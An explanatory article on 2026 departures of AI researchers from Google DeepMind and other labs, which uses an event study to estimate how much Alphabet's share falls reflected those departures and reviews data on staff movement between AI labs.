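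Gemini's record under its three leads was also mixed. They were in charge when Gemini 3 beat its rivals and alarmed OpenAI in November 2025, and also when Google neglected coding. Within months, the same people got a worse result with more chips. Someone who thinks leaders matter could reasonably answer that the coding decision was a leader's mistake, but that would also mean a famous leader doesn't guarantee good judgement.

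By July Gemini had dropped out of the top ten on rankings that emphasise coding and agents, according to *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026). In early August the head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. By mid-November Google had released two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, and Gemini is again among the strongest public models.

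That recovery shows that the lab could finish a competitive model without its former leads, but not that it can do equally well on the next one. Google said before the August departures that it had started training Gemini 4, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab, was already leading the project, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Models that Google plans entirely without Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer probably won't appear until 2027.

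### How an event study works

Investors reacted to the departures within hours, and some commentators read the fall in Alphabet's market value as the price of the people who left. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.) Economists who want to know how much a piece of news changed a company's value use an event study, which compares the actual share price movement with what they would have expected without the news:

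abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return usually comes from the market's movement that day:

expected return = α + β × market return

Researchers estimate α and β from daily prices before the event, often over about a year. β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average daily drift, usually close to zero. If β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by about 1.2%. If it falls by 5%, the abnormal return is −3.8%. Multiplying this by the company's market value gives the abnormal change in dollars.

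The researcher then compares the abnormal return with the share's usual daily movements. If the share typically strays from its expected return by 1.5% (one standard deviation), an abnormal fall has to exceed about 2.9% before chance is an unlikely explanation.

The method measures the effect of the news only if investors learned it on that day and nothing else important happened to the company. Even then, it measures a change in investors' expectations. If they had half expected a departure, the share price already reflected part of its effect.

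### Applying it to Alphabet

Alphabet's shares fell 5.08% on 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement. Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, puts the loss at $225 billion. The often-repeated figure of $250 billion is higher, perhaps because the shares were down as much as 7% during the day. On 5 August the shares fell 4.03%, a loss of roughly $175 billion according to FN2 (2026), a market-analysis site, and more than $180 billion according to 刘 and 吕.

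Alphabet was worth about $4.4 trillion before each fall, so each percentage point was worth about $44 billion. The movements of the main indexes come from two Briefing.com reports, both titled *Stock Market Update* (2026), one for June and one for August. The table subtracts the index's return, which is equivalent to setting α to 0 and β to 1.

| Expected return based on | Abnormal fall, 22 June | Abnormal fall, 5 August |
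|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.1%, $225 billion | 4.0%, $175 billion |
| S&P 500 | 4.7%, $205 billion | 3.8%, $170 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 3.8%, $165 billion | 3.2%, $140 billion |

Comparing Alphabet with similar companies shrinks the June figure much more. Amazon fell by 4.75% that day, Microsoft by 3.18% and Meta by 2.32%, an average of 3.4%. Relative to that average, Alphabet's abnormal fall was only 1.7%, or about $75 billion, which would be within the range of chance in the example above. Adding Nvidia, which fell by less than 1%, raises it to 2.3%, or about $100 billion. The result depends on which companies count as similar, and each of them also had its own news.

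Shares in large technology companies could have fallen for several reasons. In an interview published the day before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described AI as increasingly a commodity (Quartz, 2026). Investors were also worried about Alphabet's AI spending, for which it had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October. SpaceX, in which Alphabet holds a stake of nearly 5% according to Rallies, fell by 16%. This reduced the value of Alphabet's stake by about $8 billion for every trillion dollars that SpaceX had been worth.

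The timing makes it hard to estimate Shazeer's value from the share price. He announced his move on a Wednesday, and the stock exchange was open on Thursday and closed on Friday, so investors had a full trading day to sell over his departure before Jumper's news came out. If Monday's fall reflected the value of the newly announced leaver, it was mostly Jumper's value, and he is best known for his work on proteins, not on Gemini.

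If we split the $225 billion equally anyway, each man would be worth about $112 billion, some 40 times what Google reportedly paid for the Character.AI deal that brought Shazeer back. If Google had expected to lose that much, it could have offered him ten times the price of that deal to stay and still come out far ahead. Shares in Microsoft and Amazon also fell that day, though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon owns one in Anthropic, the two men's new employers.

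Investors may instead have taken the departures as a sign of existing trouble at Google. Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that Gemini was in serious trouble, which would make Alphabet worth $1 trillion less. Two insiders who know the next model well then leave for competitors in the same week, and investors raise the chance to 35%. Alphabet's value falls by $150 billion even if neither man would have contributed anything more. But investors can't tell whether the men left because of such trouble or for a simpler reason, and the investment site Motley Fool, which Kim cites, thought higher pay was a plausible reason for both moves.

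The fall on 5 August is even harder to attribute to one person. Four researchers left at once, and on the same day Demis Hassabis gave up the daily management of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Nolan, staff heard about Hassabis at the end of the London working day, about noon in New York, and the news of Dean's departure broke minutes later. By 12:25 in New York the shares were down 4.08%, according to Briefing.com's midday *Stock Market Update* (2026), almost exactly their loss at the close. The two pieces of news came so close together that even minute-by-minute prices could hardly separate their effects.

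Some of the change was also already under way. 刘 and 吕 report that Hassabis had considered stepping back for at least a year and had been handing his work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu. Alphabet also keeps a stake in what the four who left do next, because Google invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with computing power.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% on 23 July, a day without any departures, after the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion and reported its first negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004 (Fortune, 2026). Webull's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day* calls this the largest one-day loss in the company's history, and FN2's *Earnings Intelligence* puts the abnormal fall at 5.7%. Investors therefore reacted more strongly to the spending and cash flow news than to the loss of two or even four famous researchers.

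The losses didn't last either. Alphabet's shares closed at $367.46 before the June fall and at $375.36 on 4 August, the day before Dean left. Despite the July fall, they had risen 2% in about six weeks, compared with 3% for the S&P 500 and almost nothing for the Nasdaq. Strong results from Alphabet's cloud business may have offset a real loss, or investors may have decided that they had overreacted in June. An event study can't distinguish between these explanations because too much else happens over six weeks.

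### Moves between labs

The famous departures are a small part of the movement between labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

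DeepMind was therefore still growing. Zeki describes a net loss in language and multimodal models because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in a year and 15.6% of those who joined. But with two arrivals for each departure, about 31 such specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number rose even though their share of the staff may have fallen. The ratio of arrivals to departures can also fall because a lab hires more slowly, so a lower ratio doesn't contradict Google's statement that fewer of its AI staff are leaving.

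Of the people who left DeepMind over those twelve months, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. They took with them whatever they remembered of Google's experiments. Legal disputes have followed moves like these. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

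Meta's figures look worse in another dataset. 宁明亮Seerning reports that People in AI, which analyses LinkedIn profiles, found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the twelve months to August 2026 and lost 785. The departures were about 19% of its research scientists, the highest rate among the four labs compared. Zeki's ratio of 3 covers an earlier period and includes engineers, so both could be right. If so, Meta got worse at keeping people after its most expensive year of hiring. But LinkedIn profiles are incomplete, and People in AI selects researchers by keyword, so its figures are good only for rough comparisons.

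At Anthropic, the median researcher in the same data had been there for only 0.8 years. This is weak evidence about loyalty, because the research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so at least 60% would be newcomers even if nobody had left. Still, one of the leading labs built its 2026 models with a team made up mostly of recent hires, though they already had 12 to 16 years of experience on average.

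The most extreme losses were at Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up. Besides Tulloch, it lost the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz to OpenAI. Both moved again in August 2026, Zoph to Google and Metz to Meta. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members by April 2026, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026). One of them, Joshua Gross, had built the start-up's main product, Tinker.

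After losing co-founders, the company kept releasing models. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, has an unusual looped design, and Artificial Analysis counts it among the best models for the number of parameters it uses at a time. It scored 20, far below the 36 of Meta's cheap Muse Ember, but nobody can say how much of that gap comes from losing the co-founders and how much from having far fewer chips than Meta.
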